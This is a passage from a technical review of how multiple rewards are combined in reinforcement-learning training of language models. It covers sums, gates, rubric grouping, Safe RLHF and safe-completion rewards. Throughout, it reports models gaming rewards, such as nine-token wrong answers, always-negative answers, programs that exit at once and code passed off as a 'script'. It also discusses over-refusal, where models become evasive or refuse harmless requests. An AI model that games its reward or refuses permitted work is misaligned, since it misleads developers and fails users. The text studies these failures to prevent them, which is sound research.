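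On helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict filter. The reward models used in training also produced these scores, so the scores do not rule out reward hacking.

A drawback of filtering is that it can drop useful but dangerous responses, because helpfulness and safety rewards disagree on them. The harmful answer keeps only 5.7% of its signal, so either version would drop it at ordinary thresholds, removing even the small penalty that GDPO would have applied. The strict version would keep only the careful answer.

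Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that the rewards will interfere as long as a developer combines them into one advantage. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate positive policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and one negative policy $\pi^-$ that learns responses that fail on any reward. It then combines them when generating text:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y\mid x)^{\gamma}},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

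The coefficients $\alpha_k$ set the balance between rewards, and the developer can change them without retraining. All the policies are the same language model with different learned prefixes, which saves memory. However, generating each token takes as much computation as running the model once per policy.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on two sets of science questions. The overall score averages format compliance, accuracy, and the share of responses that satisfy both.

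| Model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The paper reports 71.3 for PRISM on the second model, but its component scores average 65.9. The large gain on the first model comes mostly from formatting. On the harder question set, format compliance rose from 26.3% with GDPO to 81.3% with PRISM, while accuracy rose from 28.4% to 33.0%. The GDPO baseline may also be too weak, because the paper's formula normalizes within each group a second time instead of normalizing over the batch.

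PRISM does not fully separate the rewards either. Each positive policy updates the shared model as well as its own prefix, so two rewards can still push the same parameters in opposite directions.

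## Training experiments on sums against gates

Normalizing each reward separately changes how strongly it affects the policy, but a response can still offset a low score on one reward with a high score on another. A policy can exploit this even when every score is accurate. For example, summing the scores from a correctness checker and a token counter can teach a model to give short, wrong answers.

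### Why the more reliable reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* analyzes this failure in a small setting with a primary reward, such as a point for correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as a point for brevity. The policy chooses among three actions for a single prompt. One action earns nothing. The "auxiliary" action always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary reward with probability $\eta$. The "primary" action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$. Here $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how often a serious attempt at the task succeeds.

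Let $f(R_P,R_A)$ be the combination rule. It is symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the result, as with an equally weighted sum. The auxiliary action's average lead over the primary action is then

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

The two actions earn both rewards equally often, so those cases don't affect the difference between their averages. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one only with probability $\rho$. The auxiliary action therefore has the higher average if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and the rule gives any reward for a single success. With $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and a plain sum, the auxiliary action averages 1.10 and the primary action averages 1.01.

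The theorem states that under GRPO, even a small lead for the auxiliary action makes its probability tend to 1 from any starting policy. With the rest of the group fixed, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage at every stage. In a simulation with the same $\eta$ and $\rho$, the policy started with a 45% chance of the primary action and a 5% chance of the auxiliary one. The primary action's probability rose at first, then fell almost to zero. If correctness should carry 90% of the weight and brevity 10%, the final policy is worth 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always choosing the primary action.

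The proof uses the average GRPO update instead of the random updates that occur in training, leaves out the KL penalty, and assumes that the auxiliary action always earns its reward. The takeover can be very slow. One simulation with $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$ needed a million updates to bring the auxiliary action to 99%. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the drift, but only experiments can show whether the drift matters within an ordinary training run. The proof does not cover MO-GRPO. In simulations, MO-GRPO also favored the auxiliary action when the rewards were not very compatible, but with more compatible rewards, which action came to dominate depended on the starting policy.

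A takeover is a failure only if the developer prefers the primary action, which requires $\rho\,w_P>w_A$ under the true weights $w_P$ and $w_A$. If a serious attempt succeeds one time in ten ($\rho=0.1$), the developer must value correctness more than ten times as much as brevity to prefer that attempt to a short guess.

### Paying for extras only when the anchor is met

The paper's remedy makes one reward the anchor and pays for the others only if a response earns it:

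$$R=R_{\text{anchor}}\cdot\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

With one auxiliary reward and $\lambda=1$, a correct, short response earns 1, a correct, long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0 regardless of length. GDPO's length reward for correct answers is the same kind of gate. In the three-action setting, the policy converges to the primary action for any positive $\lambda$ if the primary reward is the anchor and $\rho$ is above zero.

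Developers usually know which reward matters most. When they don't, the paper proposes training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choosing the reward that changes the model least. It measures the change as the KL divergence from the starting model per generated token, averaged over the trained copy's own responses. A shortcut is typically a response that the starting model would almost never write, so a copy that relies on one has a large divergence. On mathematics, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, and on programming 12 to 21 times as far, so the test always selected correctness. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the starting model's responses, would have selected brevity for Qwen3-4B.

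Small drift is still weak evidence that a reward deserves priority, because a broken reward that gives every response the same score would cause no drift and do best on this test.

### Mathematics and programming

The mathematics experiments paired correctness with one of two auxiliary rewards. The first gave a point for answering in under 200 tokens. The second imitated a faulty checker by giving a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

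| Training | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Brevity: share correct and short | Negative: pass@4 | Negative: share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.005 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 | 0.039 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 | 1.000 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 | 0.041 |
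| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 | 0.021 | 1.000 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.761 |
| Anchor gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 | 0.041 |

With the brevity reward, the model trained on the sum learned to skip the reasoning and write a nine-token answer. The gate kept most of the accuracy and made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. Qwen3-1.7B followed the same pattern, with a pass@4 of 0.138 with the sum, 0.453 with the gate and 0.481 with correctness alone. The gate shortened its responses by 33%.

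Lowering the weight did not reliably prevent the collapse. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers prevented it in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. In a wider test on the smaller model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this. GRPO cancels the auxiliary weight on prompts where every response is wrong, as with the length reward in GDPO's experiments.

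The minimum rule's failure is more surprising, because the rule gives no reward for brevity alone and so falls outside the theorem. But it also gives no reward for a correct long answer. At the start, almost no responses were both correct and short, so the policy had little to learn from except lucky guesses. By the end, 20.5% of its responses were correct and short, compared with 33.2% for the gated model, so the gated model would have scored higher even under the minimum rule. Giving half credit for correct long answers seems to have helped the gated model reach the better solution.

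Constraints did not prevent the collapse either. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed them in 2024 for training on several reward models at once. Their method uses Lagrange multipliers to stop the policy from raising any one score past the point where it still reflects quality. With an adaptation of this method, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.222 with the brevity reward and 0.040 with the negative-answer reward. This is a limited test of the original method, which was designed for continuous scores.

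In the programming experiments, the auxiliary reward was for speed. When the time limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, Qwen3-4B trained on the sum learned to write programs that exit immediately. Its pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.585 for the gate. With a limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, pass@4 was 0.350 for the sum and 0.595 for the gate. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 30 billion also collapsed under the sum with the negative-answer reward, and the gate prevented collapse in each case.

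These auxiliary rewards were deliberately extreme. No developer would reward negative answers on purpose, and a 200-token limit is severe for a model whose responses average almost 500 tokens. GDPO's much looser limit of 4,000 tokens reduced accuracy by only a few points. The results are good evidence that a sum can fail badly when one reward is much easier to earn, but they do not show how often ordinary reward mixtures fail this way.

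### Easy criteria that pay for a missed critical one

A rubric with 30 criteria is a sum of 30 small rewards, some far easier to earn than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how this affects training on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria and measured two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses criteria written for each question, like those in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

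Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers became four times as long. Its reply to the message "My baby has a fever" ran to about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Two language-model judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

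The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria were met. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as one that fails any response that delays urgent care. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
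| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length was not the main cause. Grouping changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on a single criterion. Suppose three criteria have equal weight and the policy meets each independently. Under a sum, improving on one raises the expected reward by the same amount however often the policy meets the others. In a group, the increase is three times that amount multiplied by the probability that the policy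 meets both of the others. If it meets each of them half the time, the increase is 0.75 times the increase under the sum, and if it meets each 90% of the time, 2.43 times. The policy therefore gains more by completing a nearly finished group than by collecting easy points elsewhere.

All-or-nothing credit is apparently not essential, because ProRubric did about as well with partial credit for each group, as did a judge that gave the whole list one overall rating. The successful versions all avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results, but none restored the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so extra material still raises the score, and its answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

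The researchers also edited 300 of the untrained model's answers to see what each reward would encourage. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points under the sum and subtracted 0.3 under grouping. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the sum, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase. The same deletion lowered the score by 0.8 points under grouping and by only 2.2 under ProRubric. A developer can run this test before training and may find that the critical criterion has too little effect under every rule.

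Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The wording of the criteria therefore mattered in science, as well as the rule for combining them.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

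Some criteria make sense only if another holds. Credit for citing evidence, for example, should depend on the facts being right. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compare three ways of handling such dependencies, using the same judge, rubrics and training setup. The flat sum ignores them. The hard gate removes a criterion's credit if its prerequisite fails. Their own method, GEAR, reduces the credit according to how likely the prerequisite is to hold:

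$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in\mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its prerequisites, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

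Suppose the evidence criterion scores 0.9 and factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.45. The flat sum gives the evidence criterion the full 0.9 credit, a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 gives it 0, and GEAR gives it 0.50. If the accuracy score rises to 0.55, the credit jumps from 0 to 0.9 under the hard gate but rises only to 0.58 under GEAR. So when a judge's accuracy scores vary around the threshold, the credit changes much less under GEAR.

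Lv and colleagues trained two models three times with each method and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Model | Flat sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies between criteria. It stopped all credit for criteria whose prerequisites had failed, but it also kept only 19% of the credit where the judge had scored both the criterion and its prerequisite at 0.5 or higher, compared with 27% for GEAR. On 300 cases that people had labeled, GEAR kept 65% of the legitimate credit and the hard gate kept 23%. This gate was unusually severe, so the results don't rule out milder ones.

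Rewording the criteria can achieve part of this gain without a new combination rule. When Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it and kept the flat sum, the average score over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, just over half of the way to GEAR's 73.3. The dependencies also have to be correct, since connecting criteria at random scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, compared with 56.7 for the flat sum.

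### Vetoes, soft gates and estimated quality

A veto is useful when the developer has found a specific trick. During training, *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If a judge decides that the response exploits a loophole, the judge writes a criterion against the trick, and any response that breaks the new criterion earns zero. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy returned Python code, which technically satisfied a criterion that required "a script".

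To test the effect of the veto itself, Li and colleagues added the same kind of criteria to the ordinary average. Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.4 on Arena-Hard with averaging and 5.3 with the veto. On InfoBench, which tests instruction following, it scored 80.8 with averaging and 82.9 with the veto. Under averaging, a response can break the added criterion and make up the lost points on others. The differences are modest, but the model also scored higher with the veto on the third benchmark.

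Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use a softer gate for AI-written search answers on the Chinese platform RedNote. They multiply a weighted average of usefulness scores by a factor based on $m$ essential scores, such as factual grounding and correct format:

$$B=\exp\!\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\Big),\qquad \delta=0.01$$

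This is close to a geometric mean, and the constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithm finite when a score is zero. The gate gets weaker as the number of essential scores grows. One complete failure reduces the reward to about 10% of its usefulness part when there are two scores, but only to 46% when there are six, so averaging many requirements this way is unsuitable for a developer who needs a real veto.

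Replacing a weighted sum of the same scores with the gate raised the average score for avoiding hallucination from 0.971 to 0.984 and the score for handling evidence from 0.586 to 0.709. Basic answer quality fell from 0.991 to 0.988. During training, the essential scores rose and stabilized before the answers became richer. These scores come from the same system that supplied the reward. Wu and colleagues also tested the gated model on live traffic. Users repeated their searches 2.81% less often than with the model before reinforcement learning, but this test did not compare the gate with a weighted sum.

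Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with item response theory, which test designers use to grade exams, and they use no gate. They treat each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad. A response of quality $z$ passes with probability $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior centered on zero. Two responses that pass the same number of criteria can therefore earn different rewards.

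With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 points across four datasets compared with a weighted sum, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. Each condition had only one training run. The method assumes that all criteria reflect a single underlying quality. It can make a rubric more informative, but meeting one more criterion always raises the reward, so easy criteria can still compensate for missing a critical one.

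### What gates cost

A gate provides no signal until some responses pass it. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight responses contain a correct one, and a reward gated on correctness provides no signal in the rest. At a success rate of 10%, 57% of groups contain a correct response. ProRubric's version with a single group had this problem. In about two thirds of its sampled groups, every response received the same reward, and its coverage was lower.

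A sum still provides a training signal on such prompts, but only from the auxiliary rewards. That signal helps if those rewards are a step toward the main goal, such as learning the format that the answer checker can read. If the auxiliary reward is for brevity, the signal is worse than none.

A smooth gate can keep some of the signal. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained on a sum of rewards for correctness and grounding in the search results, with penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the grounding reward and the penalties by $F\,\sigma(F)$, where $F$ measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. This factor is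 0 for no overlap, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match, so the agent still gets some credit for searching well when its answer is nearly correct. The agent stopped trading accuracy for good search behavior, although the evidence comes from one developer's runs.

The other objection is that a gate magnifies its judge's mistakes. Recent evidence on judge errors seems partly reassuring. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different judges. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of three frontier models, which also scored the trained policies. Policies trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored on average only 0.01 points lower (the maximum score is 1) than those trained with the best judge in each setting, and captured 95% of the available improvement.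 Grading cost almost 99% less than with the frontier models.

Judge errors sometimes did harm training, though, and the overall error rate did not predict well when they would. The weakest judge, with an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical questions, left the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its untrained score. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on those questions. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, while training with Qwen3 8B, which was judging responses from a copy of itself, produced one that scored below the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues did not identify the cause, but the contrast fits the earlier evidence from answer checkers, where random errors did little harm but errors that the policy could learn to exploit ruined training.

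All these judges' verdicts went into a weighted sum, where a mistake on one criterion changes only that criterion's share of the reward. Suppose a response meets all 12 criteria of a rubric and the judge has an independent 10% chance of getting each verdict wrong. With equal weights, the reward averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. If failing one criterion sets the reward to zero, and the reward is otherwise the share of the other 11 judged as met, the average drops to 0.81 and the standard deviation rises to 0.28. If the judge must mark all 12 as met for the response to get any reward, the response gets zero 72% of the time.

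Random mistakes like these mostly slow learning down, because good responses still earn more on average. Consistent mistakes are worse. When Li and colleagues removed the reference answers, people agreed with 67% of the judge's decisions about loopholes, down from 99%. On two of three benchmarks, the resulting model did worse than one trained on the original rubric without vetoes. The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured therefore supports using cheap judges for criteria that go into a sum. A criterion that can cancel the whole reward needs a more accurate judge, or a program if one can do the check.

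## Training experiments on helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores can rank responses to the same prompt in opposite orders. When a user asks for malware, a helpfulness score alone ranks a working program above a refusal, so training on it teaches the model to comply with unsafe requests. When a user asks how to kill a mosquito, a carelessly designed safety score ranks the refusal first because a refusal can't contain anything dangerous, so training on it teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

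A policy that cannot tell whether a prompt is harmful risks either answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. Suppose refusing a harmful prompt earns $a$ more reward than answering it, and answering a harmless prompt earns $b$ more than refusing it. Refusing then has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that the prompt is harmful exceeds $b/(a+b)$. This threshold is 50% if $a$ and $b$ are equal, and tripling $a$ lowers it to 25%. Reweighting the scores only moves the threshold, so it reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, the policy needs to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts more accurately or use a third kind of response, such as a partial answer.

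### Mixing the data

In an early Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues combined data instead of scores by training a single reward model on two sets of comparisons. One set was for helpfulness, and the other came from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies.

The ratio of helpfulness data to harmlessness data implicitly weights the two objectives. Policies that leaned too far toward harmlessness became evasive, and some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to learn. A stock refusal scores well on a harmful request, while being helpful takes many skills, so training can over-optimize harmlessness while helpfulness lags behind. A larger share of helpfulness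 data makes the policy more likely to answer.

Chittepu and colleagues describe this approach as effective but sensitive to the settings that balance the two goals. OpenAI saw similar sensitivity when it varied the mix of prompts for its rule-based rewards. A developer also cannot predict from a ratio how often the finished policy will cause harm.

### A multiplier that follows the harm

*Safe RLHF*, from Peking University, lets the developer set a limit on average harm and adjusts the weight on harmlessness during training. Crowdworkers labeled each response as safe or harmful, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

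The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The safety data train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which response 1 is the more harmful, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)-\log\sigma(s_1C_1)-\log\sigma(s_2C_2)$$

where $C$ is the cost and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. The cost model therefore has a meaningful zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks and a limit on cost requires. When the researchers used a safety classifier's logits as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

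The policy is trained on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, with the total divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the updates at a similar size. The multiplier changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-\tau)$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of the cost, $\tau$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

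The third round of training started with $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.04$ and $\tau=-3$. Suppose the average cost is 2, which is 5 above the limit $\tau$. The logarithm of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.20, so $\lambda$ becomes 1.22, and the cost's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 55%. If the average cost then drops to −5, which is 2 below the limit, the logarithm falls by $0.04\times1.22\times2=0.098$. This lowers $\lambda$ to 1.11, and helpfulness regains some weight.

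The limit was zero in the first round and a stricter −3 in the next two. After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers considered harmful had fallen from 53.1% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human ratings also rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. (A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three in four pairwise comparisons.) The multiplier explains only part of the improvement, because each round also added new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts on which earlier versions had failed.

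A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. The researchers trained on the reward minus a constant times the cost, using seven constants from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Constants of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Constants of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but still did worse than the moving multiplier. In theory, the right fixed weight reaches the same optimum as a constraint on average cost. An untried constant might therefore have matched the multiplier, or changing the weight as the policy learns may help in practice.

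### Safety margins, fixed penalties and the cost model

Chittepu and colleagues extended Safe RLHF by adding a safety margin to its constraint and a final test on held-out prompts. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns no model. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, none of 30 small training runs produced a model that violated the constraint. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have a 4% chance of producing no failures in 30 runs. GPT-4 also compared two Llama 3.2 3B models, one trained with each method, on 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred the new method's model on 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF model on 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

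Chittepu and colleagues, however, trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model. Their guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore does not establish that the responses are safe, even at high statistical confidence.

Pandit and colleagues made the opposite change. They trained a cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons, and replaced the moving multiplier with their fixed penalty on average costs above the limit. They argue that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero just because it is less safe than another response, since $K$ responses give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels.

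This argument does not fit the published Safe RLHF loss, which counts both labels again in every comparison. In the argument's example, a safe response is compared with a safer one whose cost is −0.9. If one label is counted per comparison, the loss gives the first response a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

The evidence that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords is more convincing. That model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. The new cost model rated 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. One reply that the Safe RLHF cost model rated unsafe refused to help a user steal government data and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Training on such a score gives a policy an incentive to refuse without explaining why.

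Pandit and colleagues also trained a policy with each combination of cost model and objective, and human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| Labels only | Moving multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

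Changing the cost model alone helped more than changing the objective alone, and changing both helped far more than the two separate gains combined. The prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which resembles the new cost model's training data, so the gaps may be smaller on other prompts. The size of the penalty still matters, because with a penalty of 30, every response fell on the safe side of the limit but many harmless answers lost much of their helpfulness.

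### Credit for a useful refusal

All these methods give a bare refusal and an informative one about the same safety score, and a reward model for helpfulness may not separate them by much. OpenAI's safe-completions reward addresses this directly. Yuan and colleagues score safety $s$ from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the content policy, with values in between for borderline cases. They score helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1 and multiply the two:

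$$r=h\cdot s$$

A response can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. The indirect route matters because a flat refusal can score below a harmful answer under the product. In the cleaning-products example, the flat refusal scored 0.047 and the harmful answer 0.095. If the refusal also told the user where to find reliable safety advice, and this raised its helpfulness score to 0.4, its product would be about 0.40.

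Besides the reward, OpenAI changed the supervised examples and the written policy. The examples now show direct answers, high-level answers without operational detail, and refusals with redirection. The policy's test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice for wrongdoing. A user who announces an intention to blow up a building still gets a refusal, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

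To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, trained to give safe-completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two thirds of them about illicit activity, with four responses per prompt. An automatic grader marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

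| Apparent intent | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness of safe responses, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The matched pair gives cleaner evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because GPT-5 Thinking is also the more capable model. Safety improved on prompts with unclear intent, where a policy trained only to answer or refuse risks making the wrong choice. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were less serious.

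On malicious prompts, the grader gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety information 2, and concrete alternatives 3. The large gain in helpfulness on these prompts therefore shows that the model learned to refuse in the way the reward encourages. It is debatable whether users with bad intentions benefit from better refusals, but the grader tended to classify unclear cases as malicious, so some of these users probably had legitimate reasons.

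Unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The matched pair shifted in the same direction. This fits a safety score with intermediate values, which rewards the policy for removing the most dangerous detail even if some unsafe content remains.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of responses rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

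These results support the examples, policy and reward taken together. They don't show that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them, because no version of the model was trained on their sum.

### One partly safe answer under three rules

The rules differ most on answers that are useful but reveal somewhat too much. Suppose four responses to a question with unclear intent get the scores below. For the constraint, the cost is $1-s$ and the reward is $h-\lambda(1-s)$.

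| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Constraint, λ = 0.5 | Constraint, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.95 |
| Partly safe answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The safe overview scores slightly higher when helpfulness and safety are added, and the partly safe answer scores slightly higher when they are multiplied. Multiplying removes almost all the credit when the safety score is near zero, but in the middle of the range a proportionally larger gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss in safety. Here, the partly safe answer has more than twice the helpfulness of the safe overview and half the safety. A developer who finds that trade-off too generous can square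 the safety score, which reduces the partly safe answer's score to 0.20.

Under the constraint, the partly safe answer ranks above the overview when $\lambda$ is below 0.9 and below the overview when $\lambda$ is above 0.9. The value of $\lambda$ depends on how much harm the policy's other responses cause, so the same answer might be penalized early in training but not once the policy as a whole is safe enough.

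This comparison also depends partly on the credit given for redirection. If the overview were scored only on direct help and got 0.05, the partly safe answer would win easily under the sum as well as the product.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

The other way to reduce both errors is to interpret the prompt better, which models can do by reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that safety-trained models often fail to use their reasoning this way. In their tests of four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts, the reasoning rarely explored how a request could cause harm. When it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

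SEAR rewards the policy for harmful reasoning and for a safe final answer. The idea is that working through the dangerous interpretation of a prompt helps the model recognize when a prompt isn't dangerous. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation classifier scores the reasoning for harm, with that reward capped at 0.3, and the answer for safety. On harmless prompts, the policy earns a reward for helpfulness.

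Adding the two scores on harmful prompts failed. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. This may be because, under GRPO's formula, once every answer in a group is safe, only the harm in the reasoning still varies, so it alone determines the advantages. Kim and Kumar then ignored responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning became less harmful, because a response's reasoning and answer tend to be harmful or safe together, and training on the remaining responses mostly improved safety.

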